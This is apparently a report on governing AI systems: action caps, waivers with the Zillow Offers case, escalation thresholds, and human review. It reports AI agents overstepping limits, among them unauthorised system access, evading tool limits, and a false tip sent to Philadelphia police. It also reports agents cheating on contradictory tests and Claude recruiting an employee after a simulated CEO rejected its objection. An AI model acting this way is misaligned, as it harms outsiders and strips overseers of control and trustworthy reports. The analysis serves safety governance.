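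|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.090 | 0.054 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

With a bias of 0.3, letting the agent choose any payment is worse than fixing the amount, but letting it choose up to a cap is better than either. With a bias of 0.5, the agent always pays the cap, so the shop gains nothing from the agent's knowledge and might as well fix the amount.

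The cap removes only about a quarter of the loss when b is 0.2. About four-fifths of the remaining loss comes from the 60% of customers whose correct refund is below £60. Each of these customers gets £20 too much, and the cap never affects them. Limits of this kind prevent the largest excesses but do not correct a small, steady bias.

Allowing every action within a single range is not always best. Ricardo Alonso and Niko Matouschek worked out in 2008 when a principal should also forbid some actions in the middle of the range. For example, if a shop allows only small goodwill payments and full refunds, an agent that is slightly too generous will sometimes choose the small payment because a full refund exceeds even the agent's own target.

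### Where the theory fits machines badly

The employer in Holmström's model has to take the employee's aims as given, but an organisation can change a machine's objective, and the oversight body should hold that power. The organisation can also correct the machine's output. If the shop knew that its software overpaid by exactly £20, it could subtract £20 from every proposed refund and avoid nearly all the loss. A fixed formula would not respond to the deduction, whereas a human agent who noticed it would start asking for £20 more. A model that kept learning from customers' satisfaction scores might also raise its proposals until refunds returned to the old amounts.

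Usually nobody knows the bias this exactly, and it varies from case to case. A cap suits a system that is biased in the same direction every time, but the scheduler's 40 unsafe recommendations a week have no such pattern.

The theory also assumes that the agent knows the right action, which is why the agent is given a choice. But the scheduler has no record that the lift in a patient's building is broken. Where a doctor has relevant information that the system lacks, the hospital should narrow the range of actions the system may take or limit it to making proposals.

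Squared error treats paying too much and paying too little as equally bad, but for a patient, going home too early may be far worse than an unnecessary night in hospital. If errors on the high side are k times as bad as errors on the low side, the best cap falls to 1 − b√k, provided this leaves the agent some choice. With k = 4, the shop's cap would drop from £80 to £60.

Finally, the agent in the theory controls only one quantity and cannot exceed the cap on it. In practice, a refund agent may be able to get around a cap by issuing two refunds or adding a voucher. In the tests by Li and colleagues described earlier, some agents altered the records that a restriction depended on. A limit can also exist without anything to enforce it. The trading firm Knight Capital had a position limit in 2012, but its software traded far beyond it.

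### Why no list of limits is complete

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), by computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, compares objectives with contracts. Economists call a contract incomplete when it does not specify what the parties should do in every situation. People cannot foresee every situation, writing down even those they foresee takes time, and some of what matters to them is impossible to prove in court. Designers of objectives and limits also face the first two problems, and some of what matters to them is impossible to measure.

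Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase is in its path, the robot knocks it over because the reward does not mention vases. A human worker would walk round the vase even though the employment contract does not mention vases either, because law and custom supply the missing terms. Courts read a duty of reasonable care into employment contracts, and a worker who broke the vase to save time would also face colleagues' disapproval. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems will need some way of working out what a community would read into an instruction.

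An organisation can decide what happens when its limits on an optimiser don't cover a case. Economists who study incomplete contracts pay close attention to who has the right to decide in cases a contract doesn't cover. If a hospital lists only forbidden discharges, its scheduling system has that right, since everything else is allowed. If the hospital instead lists the kinds of patient the system may handle, people keep the right to decide about everyone else. Restricting the scope is therefore safer than forbidding actions when the designers don't know what might go wrong, but it makes the system less useful.

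Even a case within the authorised scope may have changed since somebody set that scope. Howarth proposes checking again just before acting if the effects are irreversible, the system is unusually uncertain, the case is unfamiliar, the person affected objects, or staff know something that conflicts with the output. In the hospital, a porter who hears from a patient that nobody is at home would have a reason to halt the discharge, although no rule mentions porters.

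More limits also bring diminishing returns. Suppose the limit on unconfirmed home care holds back 120 patients a week, 15 of whom would have gone home unsafely. For each unsafe discharge it prevents, seven patients who could have left stay in hospital. A second limit, on patients with blood results still to come, holds back another 85 and prevents five more unsafe discharges, so 16 patients stay unnecessarily for each one prevented. The remaining 20 unsafe discharges a week have causes such as a broken lift or a carer who has quit. The hospital could write a limit for each cause it discovers, but most of those limits would come too late for the patient whose discharge revealed the problem.

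### Sanctions as an alternative

Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, doubt that written rules or training can control capable agents, partly because a model may learn a different goal from the one its trainers intended. In one experiment, agents learned to play a game in which a coin always lay at the far right of each level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but they ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. Pierucci and colleagues expect more capable agents to treat rules as similar obstacles when the rules conflict with the goals they have learned.

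One proposal is to govern groups of agents as societies govern people, by changing their incentives. A "governance graph" sets out who can act, what others can observe, which actions are penalised, and how evidence is recorded and reviewed. Monitors watch the agents as they work, and the system rewards and sanctions agents so that compliance becomes each one's best choice.

A penalty deters an agent from breaking a rule only if the expected penalty exceeds the gain. If breaking the rule earns the agent 10 points, which it keeps even if caught, and monitors catch one violation in five, the penalty must be more than 50 points. If a manager then doubles the reward for reaching the goal, the penalty must double too. A limit that the software enforces does not need adjusting when the reward changes.

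Another problem is that the proposal assumes nobody knows what goal an agent has learned, which would mean nobody knows which penalty would deter it. However, Pierucci and colleagues argue that resources help with almost any goal. If so, the threat of losing its tools or permissions might deter an agent whatever its goal is. But the threat would also give the agent a reason to hide its violations.

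Sanctions look more promising where no single action is wrong. Pricing agents can learn to keep prices high together without being told to collude, and each price might be acceptable if a shop had set it independently. A limit on one agent's price would not reveal the problem, but a monitor that compares the agents might. Pierucci and colleagues apply their framework to this case in a companion paper. A sanction comes too late to prevent irreversible harm to one person, such as harm from an unsafe discharge.

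### Overruling the system and loosening its limits

A doctor who overrules the scheduler to keep a patient in hospital uses a bed to protect that patient, whereas a manager who waives the limit on discharging patients before their home care is confirmed frees beds at some risk to safety.

The power to restrain the system and the power to waive its limits need different rules. If a doctor overrules the scheduler mistakenly, the hospital usually loses the use of a bed for a night, and the doctor has little to gain. A mistaken waiver can put many patients at risk, and the person requesting it is often the one whose results it will improve. It therefore makes sense to let many people restrain the system but only a few waive its limits.

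A waiver can be hard to recognise, because it may look like people sensibly correcting a machine.

### Zillow Offers

Zillow, a US property website, began buying houses in 2018 to repair and resell them through a business called Zillow Offers. Owners refused to sell if its offers were too low, and it lost money on the resale if it paid too much. According to Bloomberg Businessweek's *Zillow home flipping experiment doomed by tech algorithms*, local estate agents at first came up with a price, Zillow compared it with the one from its pricing algorithm, and a team at headquarters vetted the offer. Zillow later cut back these human checks to make offers faster.

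In early 2021 house prices rose faster than Zillow's models had forecast. Its offers were too low, so it earned more than expected on each house but bought too few. The *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022), filed by investors who later sued the company, draws on press reports and interviews with former employees. It reports that Zillow had set "guardrails" of plus or minus 200 basis points (2%) for its return on each home. In the first quarter, according to the complaint, Zillow made 549 basis points before interest, well above the upper guardrail, while its purchases lagged behind the annual target.

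Managers responded with Project Ketchup, a pun on catching up with a competitor, Opendoor. According to a former data scientist, they added "overlays" to the price that came out of the pricing spreadsheet rather than changing the algorithm. The data scientist put the first overlay at about 400 basis points on average, and the total by July at 700 to 800. One analyst remembered pricing a house at $800,000 and seeing $75,000 added. The analyst could change other values in the spreadsheet but not that one.

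Roughly, subtracting 400 basis points from the first-quarter return of 549 leaves 149, which is inside the guardrails. Subtracting 700 to 800 leaves a loss of 151 to 251, around or beyond the lower guardrail. This is only an indication, because the houses sold in the first quarter were different from those bought in the summer and prices were still moving. But it shows how a reasonable first correction could become excessive when managers repeated it.

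Zillow bought 1,856 homes in the first quarter, 3,805 in the second and 9,680 in the third. An employee quoted in Inman's *Zillow raced to catch up with Opendoor in a secret initiative* (2021) said the company was buying 74% of the homes whose owners asked for an offer, when executives wanted 50% to 60%. That share could have served as a secondary measure, but "no one pumped the brakes". In November 2021 Zillow closed the home-buying business, cut about 2,000 jobs and wrote down the value of its houses by up to $569 million, or about $30,000 a home.

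Staff had noticed the problem. The analyst had to review houses that had not sold after 60 or 90 days, and concluded each time that the house would have sold at the original price. Analysts complained to the machine-learning team, which insisted that the amounts were correct. When the data scientist asked a superior whether Zillow was overpaying, the superior replied that the company had an increased appetite for risk.

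Zillow blamed the difficulty of forecasting house prices. The employees put more of the blame on managers who were chasing volume. Both explanations have some merit, since the models had lagged behind the market and some increase in the offers was justified. The analyst believed that the additions reflected where the machine-learning team expected prices to be in two or three months. But The Real Deal's *Hubris vs machines vs humans* (2021) reported that, on a conference call, the finance chief described a decision to buy houses faster. A shortage of contractors also left Zillow holding houses for longer.

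The investors' account remains an allegation. *Jaeger v Zillow Order Granting Class Certification Motion* (US District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2024) let them sue as a group without deciding whether they were right, and Real Estate News (2026) reports that Zillow has asked the Supreme Court to intervene. If their account is accurate, managers used Project Ketchup to overrule the algorithm's prices and, to reach a purchase target, in effect waived the protection against overpaying that the analysts' valuations had given Zillow.

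### How common are bypassed rules?

The accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) surveyed senior AI executives and announced in September that controls were not keeping pace with autonomous systems. *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) reports that the respondents were 202 decision-makers at US public companies worth more than $1 billion. Of these, 98% had a formal AI governance policy and 26% admitted that they could not detect unauthorised agents in their systems. *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that 47% knew their organisation had bypassed its governance processes to deploy AI faster.

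EY has a commercial interest in these results because it sells help with AI controls and human oversight through a service called *Know Your AI*. Neely also reports that formal assurance reviews found problems in 92% of the organisations that used them, and assurance is one of EY's main businesses. IBM, which also sells AI services, ran the survey described in HCAMag's *Many companies bypassing IT to adopt AI*, in which more than two-thirds of executives said business units were bypassing their IT departments.

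Even a random sample of 202 would leave a margin of error of about seven percentage points on the 47%. The figure also covers any bypass at any time, so a company that once skipped a form counts the same as one that ignores its rules every week. The 47% therefore supports the claim that bypassing is widespread among large companies, but not an estimate of how often it happens or how much harm it does.

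A separate poll suggests one reason for it. In February, EY (2026) asked 500 leaders at large US technology companies who could halt an important AI project that failed safety or ethical standards. Half said their governance or ethics leaders had full authority to do so, while 42% said only the board or the chief executive could. At companies in the second group, continuing a project that breaks the rules may be easier than stopping it. In the same poll, 85% said they put speed to market ahead of exhaustive vetting.

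### Rules for waivers

An organisation that never allowed waivers would tempt people to break its limits secretly. For example, a family may have a good reason to take a patient home at eleven at night, and the hospital should be able to agree. Four rules make waivers harder to misuse.

Someone outside the business line should approve each waiver, as well as the manager who requests it. In the hospital, this could be a senior doctor whose pay and reputation do not depend on free beds. At Zillow, the data scientist believed that the pricing team set the overlays with help from an executive in the home-buying business. A person responsible for financial risk would have had less reason to want the extra purchases.

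The request should give a written reason that later evidence could contradict. "Our model underestimates price growth by 4%" is a better reason than "We need more volume" because it can be tested, and the analysts' reviews of unsold houses would have been evidence against it. The request should also name the value at risk and the cases it covers, so that permission for one patient is not applied to a whole ward.

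Every waiver should have an expiry date, and the software should restore the limit on that date unless someone approves a new request. The data scientist thought Project Ketchup had in effect ended by August, when Zillow was on course to reach its target, but did not think Zillow had removed the overlay. The analyst saw additions until November. Forgotten waivers also accumulate. A hospital that grants five a week will have 260 in force after a year if it never ends them, but only about ten at any time if each lasts two weeks.

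The organisation should count its waivers and report the number to people above the business line. The analyst estimated that the additions affected about 10% of offers at first and 90% by September. Once an exception applies to nine cases in ten, it has replaced the rule, and the organisation should either change the limit openly or enforce it. The hospital should therefore record how many decisions each waiver affected, since one waiver for a whole ward may matter more than 20 for single patients. US federal agencies must also publish their waivers for high-impact AI.

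Reporting would probably not have been enough at Zillow. Former employees said the overlays were common knowledge and came up at meetings with senior managers. If senior managers want the waiver, telling them about it changes little, so the approver from outside the business line has to be able to refuse it.

Emergencies need a separate procedure. If a major accident fills the emergency department at two in the morning, the doctor in charge cannot wait for a second signature. The hospital could let that doctor waive the ban on night discharges without one until nine, with an independent review the same day. The doctor still could not waive a legal duty, because the hospital has no power to grant exceptions to the law.

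## Escalation: which cases go to a person, and what happens meanwhile

The hospital's limit on unconfirmed home care holds back 120 patients a week, although 105 of them could safely leave. Escalation has to ensure that someone with the authority to decide looks at these patients, and that the ward knows what to do with them until then.

### Alerts, log entries and appeals

An alert notifies people that something has happened but doesn't make anyone responsible for responding. Before Knight Capital's trading losses in 2012, for example, its staff left e-mails about a software fault unread.

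A log entry only stores the event for someone to find later. In January 2026 an early version of the model Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's system during a security test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the incident because it left out a set of records. Staff identified those records only in August, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, far more than people could have read.

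The system or the staff can escalate a case before anyone acts on it, whereas an appeal usually follows a decision. Escalation can therefore protect a patient who does not know that a scheduler has listed her.

### The parts of a path

A complete escalation path specifies a trigger, a recipient with power to act, a deadline, what happens while the case waits, a next recipient if nobody answers, and a report back. Suppose the scheduler lists a patient for discharge, but nobody has confirmed her home care. The case goes to the ward's senior doctor, who can keep her in or send her home and has two hours to decide. Meanwhile, she keeps her bed and nobody books transport. If the doctor doesn't decide in that time, the case passes to the consultant on duty. The decision and the reason for it go back to the nurse who knows the patient and to the scheduler's operator.

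Without a second recipient on the escalation path, the case would be stuck whenever the senior doctor was in the operating theatre. The operator would also need the report back to learn that ten unsafe recommendations a week come from the same ward.

In *Assured Autonomy*, Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025) propose similar requirements for autonomous systems in general. They would give a system more freedom only if each safety property has a measurable signal, a response the organisation has chosen in advance and a named owner for escalation. They also want a record of the trigger, the action and the reason each time. Their proposal is a conceptual framework and has not yet been tested in a working organisation.

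### Triggers and what they miss

| Trigger | Example in the hospital | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A limit reached | Nobody has confirmed care at home | Harm that crosses no limit |
| Low confidence | The scheduler puts the chance that a patient is ready at 55% | Confident errors |
| An unfamiliar case | The first patient with a new kind of implant | Ordinary-looking cases with a missing fact |
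| A conflict between values | The patient has no care at home, but an infection is spreading on the ward | Conflicts with a value on which the system has no data |
| A trend in the totals | Readmissions from one ward double | Single serious errors, and changes that cancel out |
| Repeated complaints | Three families from one ward complain within four weeks | Harm to people who cannot complain or do not know the cause |

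A model may decline to answer because a case is ambiguous or because it is unfamiliar. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of models that can decline to answer, calls these ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection. An ambiguous case lies where either answer is plausible, while a novel one lies where the model had little or no training data (*Classification with Reject Option*, 2025). A model can be very confident in a novel case, so a confidence threshold alone does not cover both.

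The scheduler can also be confident and wrong in familiar cases. A patient whose lift is broken may have normal test results and resemble thousands of patients who went home safely. The scheduler may be 98% confident that she can leave, and no confidence threshold would catch the error because the lift is not in its data. The limits on unconfirmed home care and pending blood results catch only 20 of the week's 40 unsafe recommendations, and the other 20 are among the 795 patients who set off neither trigger. To find these, the hospital needs triggers that do not depend on the scheduler's data, such as an objection from a porter or the patient.

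Complaints are independent of the system's data, but they arrive slowly and only some people make them. Suppose one unsafe discharge in ten leads to a complaint and complaints arrive at random. The ward with ten unsafe discharges a week would receive about four complaints in four weeks, so a trigger set at three complaints per four weeks would go off in about three periods out of four. A ward with two unsafe discharges a week would set it off in about one period in 20.

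When a trigger concerns a pattern, the organisation can respond in stages. Dai and colleagues suggest narrowing what the system may do when a measure first crosses its threshold, returning to a cautious policy if the breaches persist, and requiring a person's authorisation for every commitment if the risk stays high.

### When a review is worth its cost

For a single case, escalation is worthwhile if it prevents more harm than it costs. Let p be the chance that the recommendation is wrong, d the chance that the reviewer corrects it if it is, H the harm that the correction avoids, and c the full cost of the review. Without a review, the expected loss is pH. With one, it is c + p(1 − d)H, because the hospital pays for the review and still suffers the errors that the reviewer misses. The loss with a review is lower when

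p × d × H > c.

Suppose an unsafe discharge causes £5,000 of harm and the reviewer corrects 60% of errors. A review costs £30, made up of £20 for 20 minutes of a doctor's time and £10 for delay and sound recommendations that the doctor wrongly reverses. The hospital should then escalate every case where p is above 30/(0.6 × 5,000), or 1%. If the reviewer corrects only 20% of errors, the threshold is 3%.

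This difference matters in the hospital, where the 795 patients who set off neither trigger have an average risk of about 2.5%. If the scheduler cannot tell them apart by risk, a threshold of 1% sends all of them to a doctor, and a threshold of 3% sends none. The hospital cannot assume it has the better reviewer, because people miss many of a machine's errors.

The formula is related to Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow developed in 1957 and 1970 for machines that can decline to classify an item. The rule assigns a penalty of 1 to an error and c to a refusal, so the machine should refuse when its chance of error exceeds c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a yes-or-no question with c = 0.2. The machine answers yes if the probability of yes is above 80%, answers no if it is below 20%, and otherwise refuses. Probabilities of 88% and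 96% both produce a yes, so the machine doesn't have to distinguish between them. A scheduler can therefore escalate the right cases using roughly accurate probabilities, as long as they put each case on the correct side of the threshold.

In the hospital's terms, Chow's rule assumes a perfect reviewer. With d = 1, the threshold would be 0.6%.

Research on learning to defer drops this assumption and takes into account what the person would do with each case. Suppose a review costs £30. One patient has a 10% chance of an unsafe discharge because she may not take her tablets. A doctor can hardly predict that, so d is 0.05 and the review prevents £25 of expected harm. Another patient has a 2% chance, but a call to his daughter would probably settle the matter, so d is 0.8 and the review prevents £80. The hospital should escalate only the second case, although the scheduler is more confident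 about it.

A system can learn such differences from past cases that both the model and a person answered. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) notes that most methods learn a rule for assigning cases only once, from a fixed set of records, for one model and one human. Such a rule may go out of date when new doctors join the ward. The paper instead studies how to keep learning during use which people and models are good at which cases, while keeping each one's workload within long-run limits.

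### More cases than the reviewer has time for

Reviewing 1,000 cases a week at 20 minutes each takes 333 hours, which requires more than eight full-time reviewers. One reviewer can handle 120 cases in a 40-hour week. If the hospital gives that reviewer all 1,000, each case gets 2.4 minutes.

With 20 minutes for each of the 120 patients without confirmed care, the reviewer would correct 60% of the 15 errors among them, or nine. Reviewing all 1,000 cases in the same total time would leave 2.4 minutes for each. Suppose d, the share of errors the reviewer corrects, then falls to 0.2. The reviewer would correct eight of the 40 errors, and every patient would have to wait for a signature. The hospital could say that a doctor had reviewed every discharge, but it would prevent slightly less harm.

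Limited capacity also raises the threshold. When the reviewer's week is full, the next patient in line is awaiting blood results, has a risk of about 6%, and would be spared about £176 of expected harm by a review. Reviewing a case that would prevent less harm takes time away from her, so the hospital should now escalate only cases with a risk of at least 6%, instead of 1%. *Queue & AI* (2026) derives this effect for people who check AI drafts. The threshold rises with the congestion cost of the reviewer's time and falls when escaped errors do more harm or reviews are more effective. Each extra review also makes the rest of the queue wait longer, which raises the congestion cost again.

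A high threshold like this may simply mean that the hospital has too few reviewers. A second reviewer could take the 85 patients awaiting blood results and 35 of the others, and would correct about 3.5 more errors a week. At these figures, the hospital would spend £3,600 to prevent about £17,600 of harm.

The hospital should not plan to fill every hour either. If cases arrive at random and each takes exactly 20 minutes, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of 40 minutes at 96 cases a week and more than three hours at 114. At 120 cases a week, the queue tends to keep growing.

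The right threshold therefore changes during the day. According to *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), limited expert capacity makes the downside of deferring a case depend on the current situation. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of OpenTable, a restaurant-booking company that can change the escalation thresholds of its customer-service agents when staff are short. But raising the threshold lets riskier cases through without review. If an organisation does this because someone is ill, it should record the change and give it an expiry date, as it would for a waiver.

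Wang and colleagues studied several AI agents that share one person's attention. Each agent lacks a piece of information and can search the records for it, ask the person, or carry on with work that does not depend on the answer. Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. For example, suppose there is a 60% chance that the records contain a confirmation of home care, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there. The first search has a 30% chance of success. That chance falls to 21% after one failure, 14% after two and 8% after three.

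They found that an agent with other work to do can be better off asking earlier, because the person may answer while the agent is working. The best order for answering questions depends on all the questions waiting, so scoring each agent separately cannot find it. Their method estimates how much each pair of tasks delays the other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, it cost on average 0.07% more than the best possible policy and 18% to 31% less than three common rules for when to ask. The model also lets an agent withdraw a question if it finds the answer first, which would be easy to copy in a hospital. But the model assumes the person's answers are always correct.

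### What happens to unanswered cases

While a case waits, the organisation can hold it, use a fallback or let the system's decision proceed. Suppose holding a patient overnight costs £300, including the harm to whoever is waiting for the bed, and a doctor decides correctly in the morning. The fallback is for a nurse to phone the patient's home, which costs £20 and identifies 40% of the unsafe discharges. Those patients stay overnight and the others leave. The table shows the expected cost per patient if no doctor answers by the evening.

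| Default | No confirmed care (12.5% unsafe) | Blood results to come (5.9% unsafe) | Neither trigger (2.5% unsafe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | £300 | £300 | £300 |
| Fall back | £410 | £204 | £98 |
| Proceed | £625 | £294 | £126 |

Holding is cheapest for the patients without confirmed care, and the telephone call for the other two groups. If the hospital had no fallback, discharging the patients awaiting blood results would appear slightly better than holding them. That result is fragile because it relies on an estimate that the average unsafe discharge costs £5,000. If a particular blood test could reveal something fatal, the hospital should hold the patient.

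Holding a case until a person reviews it may harm the person affected, for instance if the system delays a benefit payment or a sepsis warning. Organisations therefore need to decide, for each kind of case, what the system does by default during the wait. Often they can hold part of the work and continue the rest. For example, while a doctor considers whether a patient can leave hospital, a nurse can prepare the patient's medicines and the letter to the family doctor.

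The default also affects how quickly people want cases answered. If unanswered cases proceed, a manager who is short of beds benefits whenever the doctor is too busy to reply. If unanswered cases stay on hold, the manager has a reason to find the doctor, but also to press for a quick approval.

Slow answers make escalation less worthwhile. A review that keeps a patient in overnight costs £330 instead of £30, which raises the risk threshold for escalation from 1% to 11%. A hospital that wants doctors to see the less risky cases has to make sure they answer the same day.

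Some defaults take effect without waiting for a person to respond. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for a model's attempts to break out of a testing environment. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Ending the task is a good default for a test because staff can run it again, but a hospital can't end a patient's stay in the same way.

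### Agents that can ask or object

An AI agent can escalate a case itself if it has a way to reach a person. This only helps if the agent detects that the case needs escalating.

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested this with 300 software and database tasks. They created three to five gaps in each task by removing essential information, making it ambiguous or adding a contradiction. One database question, for example, asked about "quick pit stops" in motor races without saying how quick. Agents could ask a simulated human questions, but the human supplied a missing fact only when asked about it. The table shows the results for the database tasks, where success means solving a task in at least one of three attempts.

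| Model | Success with full information | Success when it had to ask | Gaps it resolved by asking | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |

In the software tasks, the best model solved only about one in ten. The study's design makes the drop look large, because Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that agents could hardly ever solve without asking, and one unresolved gap was enough to fail a task. Newer models may do better. But in the database tasks, the two OpenAI models resolved fewer than a quarter of the gaps, and for the rest they mostly made a confident assumption and carried on. A rule that escalates cases only when the model's confidence is low would have missed many of these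 errors.

Most of the gaps became visible only during the work. When Claude Opus 4.6 had the task description but no access to the database, it resolved 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it had access. An organisation that lets agents ask questions only at the start of a task would lose most of the benefit. Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model with a reward for resolving gaps through relevant questions. That model asked better questions and completed more tasks, and the improvement carried over from one kind of task to the other.

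Another approach is to have a separate learned rule, rather than the agent, decide when to escalate. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (2026) tested such a rule on medical diagnosis, database queries, household planning and mathematics. It reports that the rule controlled the rate of missed requests and made far fewer unnecessary ones than agents that decided for themselves.

An agent may also face instructions that it cannot honestly satisfy. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave agents programming tasks with tests that contradicted the written specification. Agents were told to put the specification first, so they could pass only by cheating. Letting them flag a faulty task for a human, which ended the run, reduced cheating on the harder set of tasks from 54% to 9% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for its o3. This option had much less effect on Claude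 Opus 4.1.

The wording of the instructions mattered too. On simpler tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% to 1% when the prompt told it to stop and explain any flawed test. On harder tasks, a similar change reduced the rate only from 66% to 54%, so the option to flag reduced cheating much more there than the instruction did. However, flagging had no drawback for these agents because the run then ended. A sales agent that has to reach a quarterly target might use the option less often. Other Claude models may also respond differently from Opus 4.1, since Opus 5.5 reliably reported the faulty test in Vaid's experiments.

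A channel for objections also needs a rule for what the system does if the recipient rejects one. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes a simulation in which Anthropic planned to launch a model that appeared to have failed a safety test. Claude raised the concern, which a simulated version of the chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected after reviewing the evidence. Claude then helped an employee challenge the apparent cover-up and coached her on whistleblowing. Anthropic called this misaligned behaviour and lists "coaching a human proxy" among the failures that its simulated case studies should help developers measure.

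Claude's persistence has some merit, because a safety objection is of little use if it ends with the chief executive who wants to launch the product. But an agent can be wrong about the evidence, and nobody can oversee an agent that carries on after every refusal. An organisation can reduce this conflict by naming a second recipient for objections who has no stake in the launch, such as the oversight body. The agent can then take a serious objection one step further without recruiting staff, and it has to accept that recipient's answer.

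### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed several cases in which its models had acted on real websites when they should have stopped. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four categories: Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get round a tool's limits. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal and notified each agency.

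Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. The option to flag a task helped OpenAI's models in this situation.

In a test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it reached a site where the public can send the Philadelphia police information about unsolved murders, and it submitted a false tip written as though it might know something about one of the cases. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, shut down the test and told the police on 7 October. The website had flagged the tip as spam, so it never reached the centre that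 vets such information. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

The tip went undetected for 72 days, and Anthropic took another nine to report it. A rule requiring staff to report any such incident within a day would have removed only about a tenth of the delay. A trigger based on the action could have prevented the longer part, because the software would hold any form addressed to a real organisation until a person approved it. This works even when the model doesn't flag the form for review. In a test that visits pages at random, reviewers might have too many forms to approve, but the software could block the forms instead, since nobody needs them to arrive.

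Anthropic has added a validation step for future tests of this kind. It has turned off internet access in all internal testing until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. The police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic told them. When a system can act on outsiders, its escalation path also has to specify who will inform them and how soon.

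## Effective and nominal human review

The escalation calculations were based on a doctor with 20 minutes per case correcting 60% of the scheduler's errors. Few organisations know this figure for their own reviewers, and in some it is zero. Review that cannot change the outcome is nominal and cannot lower harm. Effective review does lower harm, even after counting the delay it causes and the sound decisions the reviewer wrongly reverses.

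In 2020 England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor, notes that Ofqual had an external advisory group. The group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm, so its review was nominal. In other cases, reviewers have the power to stop a bad decision but usually fail to notice it.

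### What a reviewer needs

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. The least demanding way to do this is a handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. Error detection is harder, because the person has to spot bad outputs while the system appears to be working. The most demanding is synergy, in which the person corrects the bad outputs and leaves the good ones unchanged, so that the two together do better than either would alone.

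One framework divides oversight into at least three layers. In the real-time layer, someone such as a ward doctor corrects single outputs before they cause harm. In the systemic layer, technical staff review many cases together and retrain or redesign the system. In the compliance layer, an officer enforces laws and contracts, for example by using patients' reports to demand retraining. The layers are roles, so a doctor who blocks one discharge and also reports a pattern is working in the real-time layer and providing information to the systemic layer.

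In every layer, people have to monitor the system and intervene when something is wrong. The table lists the conditions Gaube and colleagues set, the first three for monitoring and the other two for intervention, with invented examples of failure from the hospital.

| Condition | What it requires | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Information available | The relevant facts reach the reviewer in time | A blood result arrives after the doctor has signed |
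| Information detected | The reviewer notices them | The result is on the fourth screen of the record |
| Information interpreted | The reviewer understands what they mean | The doctor reads a lower temperature as recovery, when it is the effect of a drug |
| Capability | The reviewer has the authority, skill and willingness to act | A junior doctor is afraid of annoying the bed manager |
| Feasibility | Acting is still possible, at a bearable cost | The patient is in the ambulance and someone else has the bed |

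The EDPS adopts four similar criteria from a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues. The reviewer needs a way to intervene, the relevant information, real freedom to overrule the system, and "fitting intentions", meaning a commitment to reducing the risk to the people affected. Staff on the Robodebt programme had the power to correct its debt notices, but management set targets for the number of notices, and many employees processed them without a proper check.

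Human reviewers can also fail to act as intended when they have no target to meet. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, some of whom received recommendations from an AI system, either a version designed to reduce bias or one that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair version than the unfair one, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. An organisation that relies on staff to protect a value missing from the system's objective therefore has to show them that it wants that value protected.

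### Two reviewers with one duty

Gaube and colleagues tested their framework on an invented hiring system that scores applicants from 0 to 100 from recorded interviews. The system's transcripts of the interviews are worse when the sound is poor or English is not the applicant's first language. A hiring manager checks individual scores, a technician watches the totals, and compliance officers assess possible discrimination. When the researchers wrote down everyone's roles and thresholds, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave oversight to the other.

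Their plan suggests how this could happen. Both the technician and the compliance officers are allowed to stop the scoring or to warn the other layers instead. Everyone is told to use their own discretion, so warnings could circulate while the system kept running. This was a paper exercise, so it shows a gap in a plan but doesn't estimate how often real overseers fail in this way.

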